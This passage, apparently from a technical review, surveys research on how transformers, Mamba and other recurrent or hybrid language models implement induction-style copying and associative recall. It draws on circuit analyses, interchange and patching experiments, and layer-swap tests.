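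The same broad arrangement appeared in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Unlike the circuit in Pythia-160M, those in the larger models also used heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

Rivière and Trott found a related change in the original Pythia-14M. Disabling one of their two main heads did more harm early in training, and disabling the other did more harm later. A list of head numbers from a finished model can therefore be wrong even for an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

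### Whether the predictions converge

If different heads perform the same computation, models from different seeds should still make similar predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel tested this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), using five *PolyPythias* seeds at each of the five sizes. They measured how much next-token probabilities differed between seeds, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities.

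The models' predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models were mostly learning how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context and their predictions moved sharply apart, even though every model was improving at predicting text. After about step 2,000, the predictions slowly became more alike again, faster in the larger models. The smallest models' predictions were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start.

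The turning point coincided with a rise in in-context learning, which Fehlauer and colleagues measured as the improvement in predicting a token from 400 preceding tokens instead of 50. They suggest that induction heads may help to stabilise training. This is plausible, because any head that copies "leys" after a second "Durs" makes the same prediction. But they did not score any heads, and the learning rate also stops rising at around this point, at the same step in every run, which could have helped to bring the predictions back together.

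## Attention-free models trained on small recall tasks

Every language model discussed so far has attention heads, which can access any earlier token directly. State-space models, the best known of which is Mamba, have none. They process text one token at a time and carry forward a state, a block of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. This saves a lot of memory, but the models can recall only what the state still holds. They can't contain induction heads as defined in 2022, because they have no attention weights from which to compute a prefix-matching score. They might still continue repeated text by the same steps as a transformer.

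Researchers usually study recall in attention-free models with an associative recall task, in which the model reads key-value pairs and must return the value for a queried key. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is "3".

### Copying with a fixed-size state

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer circuit that can do this. It relies on a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens just before it. Every standard Mamba layer has one before the part that updates the state.

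Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The convolution makes both $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ available at position $t$, and the model adds their product to its state:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + x_t\, x_{t-1}^\top$$

The state is now a table with one column for each possible preceding token. After "C 3", the column for "C" contains "3". To read the table, the model multiplies it by the current token:

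$$y_t = S_t\, x_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \,(x_{\tau-1} \cdot x_t)$$

The product in brackets is 1 if the token before position $\tau$ is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. So when "C" appears again, the output is "3". An induction head that works by K-composition also compares the current token with the token before the source.

With 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary, such a table would have 67 million entries. A realistic model gives each token a much shorter vector instead. These vectors are only roughly perpendicular, so every stored pair with the wrong key adds a small error to the answer. Koren and colleagues show that the errors mostly cancel if the number of entries in the state grows in proportion to $F \log V$, where $F$ is the number of pairs and $V$ the vocabulary size, and prove that a state that grows more slowly can't be reliable.

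They then looked for the circuit in trained Mamba models by translating the state back into the vocabulary. They could not simply search for particular weights, because rotating all the vectors in one matrix and undoing the rotation in the next changes the weights but not the computation. The translated state closely resembled the table of key-value pairs in the text.

### Early tests of behaviour

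Before Mamba, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) introduced H3, an attention-free layer designed for recall. One part of the layer holds the last few tokens, and a second part stores a value if the right key came just before it. A two-layer H3 model scored 99.8% on a very small recall task, with sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10, where guessing would score 25%.

Fu and colleagues also used a task they called "induction head". A special marker appears once in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. Gu and Dao (2023) used a comparable task in *Mamba*, which introduced the architecture. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. Mamba answered perfectly even at the longest length, while no other model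 worked beyond twice the training length.

The researchers measured only whether the answer was right, so despite the task's name, these results don't show which mechanism the models used. The version with a fixed marker doesn't require general induction, because a model can learn to save whatever follows the marker and ignore everything else, without comparing two arbitrary tokens. Gu and Dao explain Mamba's success similarly, saying that it selectively remembers the relevant token. This would also explain why sequence length made no difference to Mamba. The transformers in the comparison could solve the task at 256 tokens but not at much greater lengths, so models with similar scores at the training length may have solved it in different ways.

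### Corrupting a key and restoring it

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, examined the internal workings of small two-layer networks of several designs. They trained the networks on sequences of 32 key-value pairs followed by one query, with 8,192 possible keys and values. For each design they tried five widths, from 16 to 256 numbers per token, and a range of learning rates.

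The designs included ordinary attention, Mamba, H3, Based, DeltaNet and Hyena. Based has a short-convolution layer followed by a layer of linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and so can use a fixed-size state. DeltaNet also keeps a fixed-size state, but partly erases the old value under a key when it writes a new one. Hyena relies mainly on very long convolutions.

To trace how a model finds the answer, Arora and colleagues used an interchange test. They replaced the relevant key, such as the earlier "C" in the example above, so that the sequence no longer indicated which value to return. Then they ran the model on this corrupted sequence and, between the first and second layers, swapped in the vector from the original sequence at one position. If this restores the right answer, the information the model needs must have been at that position.

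- *Recovery at the value* ("3") means that the first layer has already moved information about the key to the value. The second layer can then match the query against it, as an induction head does.
- *Recovery at the query* (the final "C") means that the first layer has already found the answer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.
- *Recovery at the key* (the earlier "C") means that the information has not yet moved, so the second layer must do all the work.

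The table gives the average probability of the correct answer at width 256, in per cent. Guessing among the 32 values in the sequence would give about 3%.

| Design | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
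| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based recover completely at the value and hardly at all elsewhere, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recover only at the query. H3 failed to learn the task, although it scored near-perfectly on the much smaller one.

Mamba didn't need a second layer, since it reached 96% accuracy with one layer and 91% with two. Attention failed with one layer, and so did Based, which consists only of its convolution at that depth.

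However, the preferred layer can vary within a design. At width 32, Mamba recovered at the key (70.9%, against 74.4% for the original sequence), so its second layer performed the whole task. Some scores probably also depend on luck in training, since DeltaNet reached 85% at width 64 but only 56% at width 128, and extra width should not make the task harder.

### What Mamba's short convolution does

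The test between layers shows that Mamba finds the answer within a single layer, but not how. Arora and colleagues suspected that the short convolution was responsible. In Mamba, it normally covers the current token and the three before it. They retrained the models with convolutions covering three, two or one tokens, and with no convolution. Mamba learned the task when the convolution covered at least two tokens, but performance fell to almost zero when it covered only one or was removed. This is the expected result if the convolution joins each key to its value, because a convolution that covers only one token gives no access to the preceding token.

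They then corrupted the key again and restored the convolution's output at individual positions. The convolution usually carried information about the key to the *next key*, not to the value. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned anything, restoring the output at the next key brought back the answer. In "A 2 C 3 F 9", for example, information about "C" was at "F". Only one model held this information at the value, in its second layer.

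The model can write the pair into its state one step late because the four-token window at "F" is "2 C 3 F", which still includes both "C" and "3". A pretrained Mamba model shows a similar delay of one position. Models with a two-token convolution also learned the task, even though their window at "F" no longer includes "C". They probably join the pair at the value, as in the circuit that Koren and colleagues describe. If so, where Mamba joins a pair depends partly on the width of its convolution.

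Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, since it first associates the key with the value and then retrieves the value. They missed this in their first test because they examined the model only between layers, and Mamba completes both steps within a single layer. The conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on a broader definition of induction than their original one, which required the association to be at the value.

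### How necessary the convolution is

Other experiments suggest that the convolution is less essential. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier comparisons had sometimes missed. At a well-chosen rate, one-layer Mamba scored 99% with its convolution and 98% without it. They didn't identify the circuit that the model without the convolution used.

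Adding a convolution to one-layer attention raised its accuracy from 2% to 99%. Applying the convolution to the keys alone was enough, which fits the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues, since both make the preceding token part of each key. Applying it to the values alone also worked. This is harder to explain if the convolution excludes later tokens, because the value at the earlier "C" would then contain information about the tokens before it but not about the "3" after it.

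The one-layer attention model without a convolution also showed a sudden drop in loss, similar to the one that accompanies induction heads in deeper transformers, but its accuracy hardly changed. A sudden drop in loss by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned induction.

The disagreement about Mamba may come partly from the training task. Arora and colleagues gave each sequence a single query, while Okpekpe and Orvieto used several, which gives the model more to learn from in each sequence. Arora and colleagues tried learning rates across three orders of magnitude, so a badly chosen rate is not an obvious explanation for their result. However, if Mamba learns the task only within a narrow range of rates, that range could fall between the ones they tried.

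Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, changed one part of the model at a time while keeping the state size fixed. Their one-layer models had about 29,000 parameters and had to recall values from 32 key-value pairs. Adding a short convolution raised the accuracy of a gated version of DeltaNet from 52% to 98%, and that of a simplified Mamba-2 from 15% to 59%.

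With a tuned learning rate, the DeltaNet model reached 87% without a convolution, which means much of the original difference came from how easily it trained. The Mamba-2 model still reached only 17%. With a larger state, however, every design tested solved every version of the task. The convolution therefore seems to make recall easier to learn and reduce the state it needs, without being essential.

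In a second task, the models had to remember four pairs while reading irrelevant tokens before the query. All the attention-free designs scored no better than chance, even though some could store 32 pairs in the first task. Boesch and Wee then varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, without changing the architecture, and seven of ten runs of the DeltaNet model with a convolution learned the task. When they instead kept the distance fixed and added more queries to each sequence, only one of ten did. A failure on a small recall task can therefore result from the training procedure or the random seed, which may also explain H3's score of 1%.

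### Mamba-3 without a separate convolution

A newer version of Mamba has no separate short convolution. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, changed the state update so that it includes the previous input as well as the current one:

$$S_t = a_t\, S_{t-1} + b_t\, x_{t-1} w_{t-1}^\top + c_t\, x_t w_t^\top$$

Here $S_t$ is again the state, the write vector $w_t$ determines where in it the model stores the input $x_t$, and the numbers $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ control how much of each term it keeps. This amounts to a convolution over two tokens inside the update. The researchers also added constant terms, called biases, to the vectors that control writing and reading. At 440 million parameters, the new model had a perplexity of 15.7 on ordinary text, and adding the old convolution back made it slightly worse, at 15.9. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

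However, the new update doesn't join a key to its value as the old convolution can. Each of its two products combines a token with its own write vector, but the circuit described by Koren and colleagues needs the product of a token with the one before it. If the biases give the write and read vectors each a constant part, the layer also outputs a fading average of recent tokens, which a later layer could use to identify what came before a value. That would be a two-layer solution like a transformer's, but Lahoti and colleagues did not examine the circuits.

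Whatever the mechanism, Mamba-3 could still retrieve information after the change. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 40.1 on questions about a passage, compared with 39.1 for Mamba-2. On extracting facts from semi-structured data, it scored 28.5, compared with 30.7 for Mamba-2. A transformer trained on the same text scored higher on both tasks, with 46.6 and 48.9 respectively.

### A task where keys and values are apart

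In standard associative recall, the value always comes directly after its key, so a short convolution is well suited to joining them. In ordinary language, related words can be further apart. To complete "The chicken was eaten by" after "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a model has to connect "John" with "chicken", and those words would be further apart if the sentence began "John decided to have chicken".

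Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall. A set of random grammar rules generates each sequence as a tree in which some symbols are the parents of others. The model receives only the sequence and has to output the parent of a given symbol. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so looking back a fixed number of tokens is not enough to find the parent.

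Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task, and at most widths it again retrieved the answer directly. Without its convolution, it still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4% at width 256, slightly more than Based (92.2%). In the interchange test, Mamba without a convolution now recovered mainly at the value, which here is the parent. Its first layer had moved information about the key there, and its second layer used this to retrieve the answer. A two-layer transformer divides the work between its layers in the same way, although Mamba's layers have no attention heads.

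Apart from distance, the new task also differs from the first in that it has only 20 symbols instead of 8,192 and the models trained for twice as many passes through the data. Either difference might explain why Mamba didn't need a convolution here. Models can also partly memorise which parents are likely, because one fixed set of rules generates all the sequences. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs out of training, attention scored 96% on familiar pairs and 68% on new ones. Mamba also generalised to new pairs, but less well.

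### The same algorithm on different parts

The table compares the solutions that Arora and colleagues found.

| | Joins key and value | Usually holds the pair at | Retrieves the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | attention in the first layer | the value | attention in the second layer |
| Based | short convolution in the first layer | the value | linear attention in the second layer |
| Mamba, adjacent pairs | short convolution | the next key | the state, in the same layer |
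| Mamba without a convolution, tree task | the state in the first layer | the value | the state in the second layer |

Whether these count as one algorithm depends on how finely one describes it. All four join a key to its value and later use the query to retrieve that value. This description is coarse, but it correctly predicts that one-layer attention will struggle until it has access to the preceding token, and that Based needs a layer to associate keys with values before its linear attention can retrieve anything. It also excludes a model that has only memorised which value usually goes with each key.

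If algorithms are distinguished by the positions and layers they use, the models implement at least two. A researcher who knew only the transformer circuit would look for the pair at the value token, between two layers, and would find nothing there in most of the Mamba models. The rotations described by Koren and colleagues show that even two Mamba models that perform the same computation can have different weights.

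The form of storage differs as well. Ignoring the scaling of the vectors, an attention head with the preceding token in its keys computes

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{\tau} x_\tau \exp(x_{\tau-1} \cdot x_t)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp(x_{\tau-1} \cdot x_t)}$$

Removing the exponential and the division from this formula gives the formula for the Mamba circuit. The matching rule is the same, but the exponential lets a transformer make the weight on wrong keys arbitrarily small, and the transformer keeps every key and value separate until a query arrives. Mamba has already added all the pairs together by then, so the wrong ones interfere with the answer. When a text contains twice as many pairs, a transformer simply stores twice as many keys and values, while the Mamba circuit needs a state about twice as large to recall them equally well.

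## Copying in pretrained Mamba and other recurrent language models

Language models trained on ordinary text have to learn much more than the small networks in the previous section, which only had to learn recall. Copying could therefore happen in a different part of the network or work differently. Researchers have looked for it in released Mamba models and in hybrids, which combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers.

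### One layer of Mamba-130M

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) was the first paper to compare induction circuits in a pretrained Mamba model and a transformer. It used Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which are similar in size, use the same tokeniser and were trained on the same dataset. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, because a Mamba layer has no separate MLP.

To find Mamba's circuit, they used random sequences of the form A B … A, with the second A between 8 and 128 tokens after the first. Their method, path patching, reverses the interchange test described earlier. They corrupt the sequence by replacing B or the first A, then copy a single internal value from the corrupted run into the run on the original sequence. They let the change reach the output only along chosen paths and measure how far the logit of B falls.

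They worked backwards from the output. First, they replaced each layer's state just before the second A. Then, for the layer that mattered most, they replaced what entered the state at each position. Finally, they replaced what entered that layer's short convolution. The table gives the range of average effects over the five distances.

| Value replaced | Change in the logit of B |
|---|---|
| State of layer 17 | −8.1 to −10.2 |
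| State of layer 20 | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Input to layer 17's state, at B | about 0 |
| Input to layer 17's state, at the token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution, at B (B changed) | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution, at A (A changed) | −8.3 to −11.4 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution, at the token after B | −0.1 to 0.3 |

These effects are large, since lowering a logit by 8 divides the token's odds by about 3,000 if the other logits stay the same. Layer 17's state therefore contains information about the pair when the second A arrives, and that information entered the state at the token after B. The last row shows that earlier layers had not moved B to that position. Layer 17's own convolution brings A and B together there.

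Wang and colleagues describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but layer 12 may be an exception. In their figures, replacing its state lowered the logit by about 2 at distances of 64 and 128 tokens, more than replacing layer 20's did. At shorter distances, the effect of replacing layer 12's state was small and changed sign. The first step also blocked any influence that passed through another layer's state, so it could miss a layer that helps indirectly.

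The circuit is also higher up in Mamba than its counterpart is in Pythia. Layer 17 is almost three-quarters of the way up Mamba, while Pythia-160M's strongest induction head is about a third of the way up. The comparison is rough because the two locations come from different kinds of test.

### One position late

In the Dursley example, a transformer stores the pair at "leys", where the previous-token head has written "urs". In Mamba, the pair enters the state one token later. Arora and colleagues subsequently found the same in most of their small Mamba models.

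Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They also saw it in sentences like the John and Mary examples, where information about each name entered the state at the token after the name. They do not know why Mamba stores the pair one token later than "leys", since the convolution at "leys" already covers "urs" and Mamba could in principle store the pair there.

From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Both combine a token with the one before it, store the result, and retrieve it when the earlier token appears again. The experiments support this for Mamba. Changing the first A lowered the logit of B, so the model was not just favouring any token that had appeared earlier. But Wang and colleagues did not examine how the second A selects the right pair from the state, and they relied on earlier work for transformers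 instead of running the same tests on Pythia.

They acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative and doesn't measure how similar the two are. They did measure similarity between features. The best match in Mamba for a Pythia feature had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the best match in a Pythia model trained from another seed. They repeated the feature comparison with RWKV, another recurrent design, and got slightly lower figures, but they did not look for RWKV's induction circuit.

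Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later reached a different conclusion about copying in Mamba-130M, but on weaker evidence. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, they gave the model repeated sequences and found that its recurrent states at matching positions were very similar, which they interpret as recognition of the repeated pattern. They also report that induction in Mamba needs longer contexts than in transformers and strengthens as the context repeats.

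Similar states do not show that the model uses them to copy. A state depends heavily on the most recent tokens, so two positions that follow the same tokens will tend to have similar states even in a model that never copies. Replacing a state can test whether the model uses it to copy, because the prediction will stay the same if it does not. Mohan and colleagues intervene on Mamba's layer 20, which they identify as a bottleneck for information in general, but not to test induction. The path-patching results also suggest that long contexts are unnecessary, since layer 17 had a strong effect after a single earlier occurrence only eight tokens back.

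### The same phases of training

Finding out when recurrent models learn to copy requires examining them during training, not only after it. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared models over training using 1,418 checkpoints. Most came from 18 small models they trained, with six seeds each of the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV designs. For each seed, they trained all three designs on the same text in the same order, about 2.1 billion tokens.

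At each checkpoint, they recorded the probability that the model gave to particular words in natural sentences. They compared these probabilities with how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a large body of text, and how close its meaning is to that of the earlier words. In all the models, predictions first came to reflect word frequency, then moved towards the statistics of longer word sequences, and finally changed more slowly. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between different architectures.

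This is strong evidence that the three designs learn similar things in a similar order, but it is little evidence about their circuits. The three quantities are properties of the text, and any model that predicts text well has to reflect them, whatever circuits it uses. A transformer could store common word sequences in its MLPs and a recurrent model could store them elsewhere, and these measurements would be the same. The test also gave the models little to copy, because each word appeared in a single sentence and few sentences repeat a pair of words. Two models could agree almost perfectly on it even if only one could continue a repeated random sequence.

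The simple quantities also explain less as training goes on. Early in training, they together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, but this later fell to little more than half for the largest Pythia models. The remaining variation could have different causes in different architectures. Michaelov and colleagues leave open whether the circuits that predict common word pairs in transformers have counterparts in Mamba and RWKV.

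The 18 models' public checkpoints could be used to find out when each design learns to copy. The models trained on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained small transformers with the same batch size and sequence length, also on web text, and induction heads began to form after about 810 steps. The new transformers trained for 4,000 steps and have 73 checkpoints each, so the change should fall well within the period the checkpoints cover. Testing all three designs on repeated random tokens would show whether Mamba and RWKV begin to copy at the same point as the transformers. The test would require only the models' predictions, not a prefix-matching score.

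### Gather and aggregate heads

The short convolution can join two tokens only if they are close together, but many practical tasks require a model to retrieve something longer than one token. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied one such task, MMLU, in models with seven or eight billion parameters. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must both judge which option is right and find the letter beside it.

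They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with two Mamba models. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba design. Llamba-8B uses Mamba-2, and its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Bick and colleagues removed layers from the top of each model until removing one more would have made its MMLU score collapse. In the pruned models that remained, the last two layers contained a mechanism with two steps:

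1. A *gather head* condenses each answer option into the option's last token, usually a line break.
2. An *aggregate head* in the next layer looks back from the end of the prompt to these summaries and retrieves mainly the one for the right answer.

Researchers can rewrite Mamba's state update as a table of weights from each position to every earlier one, which lets them treat parts of a Mamba layer as heads. In the original Mamba design, each head is a single channel, and Falcon-Mamba has 8,192 channels per layer. The next table shows the pruned models' accuracy after the researchers removed all the other heads from the last two layers. Guessing would score 25%.

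| Pruned model | Gather and aggregate heads kept | Both kept | Only aggregate kept | Only gather kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

The pruned Llama reached 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head. The pruned Llamba needed two to reach 95%, and the pruned Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%, though four channels in Falcon-Mamba are much smaller components than one head in Llama. The table also shows that in Llama neither head was useful without the other, while the Mamba models kept part of the ability when only one step remained.

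To check what the heads were doing, Bick and colleagues further restricted the gather heads to tokens within the same option and the aggregate heads to the summaries. Accuracy stayed the same in all three models, which is good evidence that the two-step description is right. Llamba adds little to the case that different architectures develop the mechanism independently, because it learned by imitating Llama and its heads are in the same two layers, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba is a better test, and its heads are also about halfway up the network, in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

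Pruning makes the heads look more important than they are in complete models. Removing ten retrieval heads from the complete Llama lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 68.1% to 61.9%, although removing 20 lowered it to 38.1%. Removing 30 from the complete Llamba lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues attribute Llamba's small drop to redundancy. Mamba's weights change gradually from token to token, so each head picks out the right summary less sharply and the model spreads retrieval over many heads.

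This redundancy makes it hard to say which heads form the circuit. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with Mamba models' strong response to boundary tokens such as line breaks. The researchers found that the channels they had singled out carried the effect in the original Mamba, but they could not trace it to a unique set of heads in Mamba-2.

### How this differs from induction

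Gathering and aggregating broadly resembles induction. In both, an early step writes information about nearby tokens into a later token, and a second step retrieves it from far away. But a gather head summarises a whole phrase, while a previous-token head passes on only one token. An induction head finds its target by matching the current token to an earlier occurrence, whereas the aggregate head at the end of an MMLU question has no repeated token to match and has to find the option that best answers the question.

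The difference is smaller in another of their tasks, where the prompt lists pairs such as "scallops:84" and then asks for the value of "scallops", so the query does repeat an earlier word. With 20 pairs, the complete Llama answered 85.6% correctly, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. The same heads therefore help with something close to associative recall. Bick and colleagues did not test literal copying, which they leave as a question for further study.

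They also dispute the finding by Arora and colleagues that transformers store an association and retrieve it in a later layer, while state-space models usually retrieve the answer directly. They suggest that small models trained on artificial tasks can develop mechanisms that do not carry over to real language models. However, the pretrained Mamba-130M joins and retrieves a pair within layer 17, much as the small models did. The length of the retrieved text may explain the difference better. An adjacent pair fits inside a convolution that covers four tokens, but most answer options do not, so the model needs an earlier layer to condense them. On Arora and colleagues' tree task, Mamba without its convolution divided the work between two layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

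### What attention takes over in hybrids

Hybrid models have both attention and recurrent layers, so they can show which part of retrieval is done by attention when both are available. In Zamba2-7B, which is mostly Mamba-2, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from retrieving anything at the final position. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, even though all the Mamba layers were intact, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%.

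They also ran the reverse experiment, starting with a version of Llamba whose layers had been trained one at a time to imitate Llama's. This version scored only 33% on MMLU. Putting back Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and putting back a single attention head from that layer raised it to 44%. Replacing most other layers had little effect or lowered the score.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found an even sharper division in the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Without attention, the models retrieved nothing correctly, while keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a less sharp division in Alibaba's hybrid Qwen3.5. Removing attention hurt performance on questions about a passage more than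 removing the recurrent layers did, while the reverse was true for ordinary text prediction.

These removal tests show that hybrids need attention for retrieval, but they don't show what the recurrent layers contribute. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, investigated this in Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0. Qwen3.5's recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, a relative of the DeltaNet described earlier, while Granite's use Mamba-2. The models read eight pairs such as "mango=wood", then had to complete a sentence with the value paired with one of the words. The last token before the answer was a formatting mark, so an ordinary induction head at that position would have had nothing useful to match.

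In the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, attention in layer 19 looks up the answer. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same pairs but different questions, and copied the output of recurrent layers 16 to 18 at the final position from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the recurrent state of these layers worked equally well. Further tests showed that the layers mainly determine the attention head's query. They carry "mango" to the end of the prompt, where attention uses it to find "wood".

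Removing the same three layers did not reduce accuracy, even though the model normally uses them. Without them, layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers made up for the loss. In smaller models with less backup, removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5 and zero in Granite.

This arrangement is similar to Q-composition, with recurrent layers in place of the earlier attention head. How the model connects "wood" with "mango" is less clear. Zeng and colleagues compare the first three recurrent layers to a gather head, but they also found that retrieval remained perfect when they replaced what these layers do with a linear function of each token on its own. Such a function cannot move information from "mango" to "wood", so some other layer must make the connection, unless the model finds the value by its position.

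In their most striking experiment, they removed the recurrent layers that prepare the query in Granite's seven-billion-parameter model and inserted those from Qwen3.5, using fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when they inserted nothing and 18% when they inserted the same layers with the recurrent part switched off, so the translation alone cannot explain the success. Moving Granite's layers into Qwen3.5 gave an accuracy of only 46%, compared with 35% with nothing inserted and 75% for the intact model under the same conditions. Two smaller models worked with each other's layers, with accuracies of 92% and 95%. Successful swaps are much stronger evidence that components share a function than similar circuit diagrams are.

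Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, reached a similar account with a task that requires two steps. Suppose a prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, a model must first find "Alice" and then use that name to find "garden". They copied the model's internal vector at the final token from one story into another, in which Alice was somewhere else. If the vector contained the answer, the model would give Alice's place in the first story. If it contained her name, the model would give her place in the second. If it contained the position of the relevant fact, the model would give the place found at that position in the second story.

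In Nemotron-H, a hybrid from NVIDIA, the vector mainly carried the name before the last attention layer and mainly the answer after it. It also carried a weaker trace of the fact's position. Attention accounted for 95% of the conversion from name to answer, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use it. In all twelve models tested, including ordinary transformers, the largest step in the conversion happened in a layer with attention.

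Recurrent layers can sometimes do the lookup too. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the new fact being the answer by between 1.3 and 2.7. The effect depended on the name rather than on the fact's position in the text. So at least these four hybrids don't retrieve exclusively through attention, although attention still does most of the retrieval.
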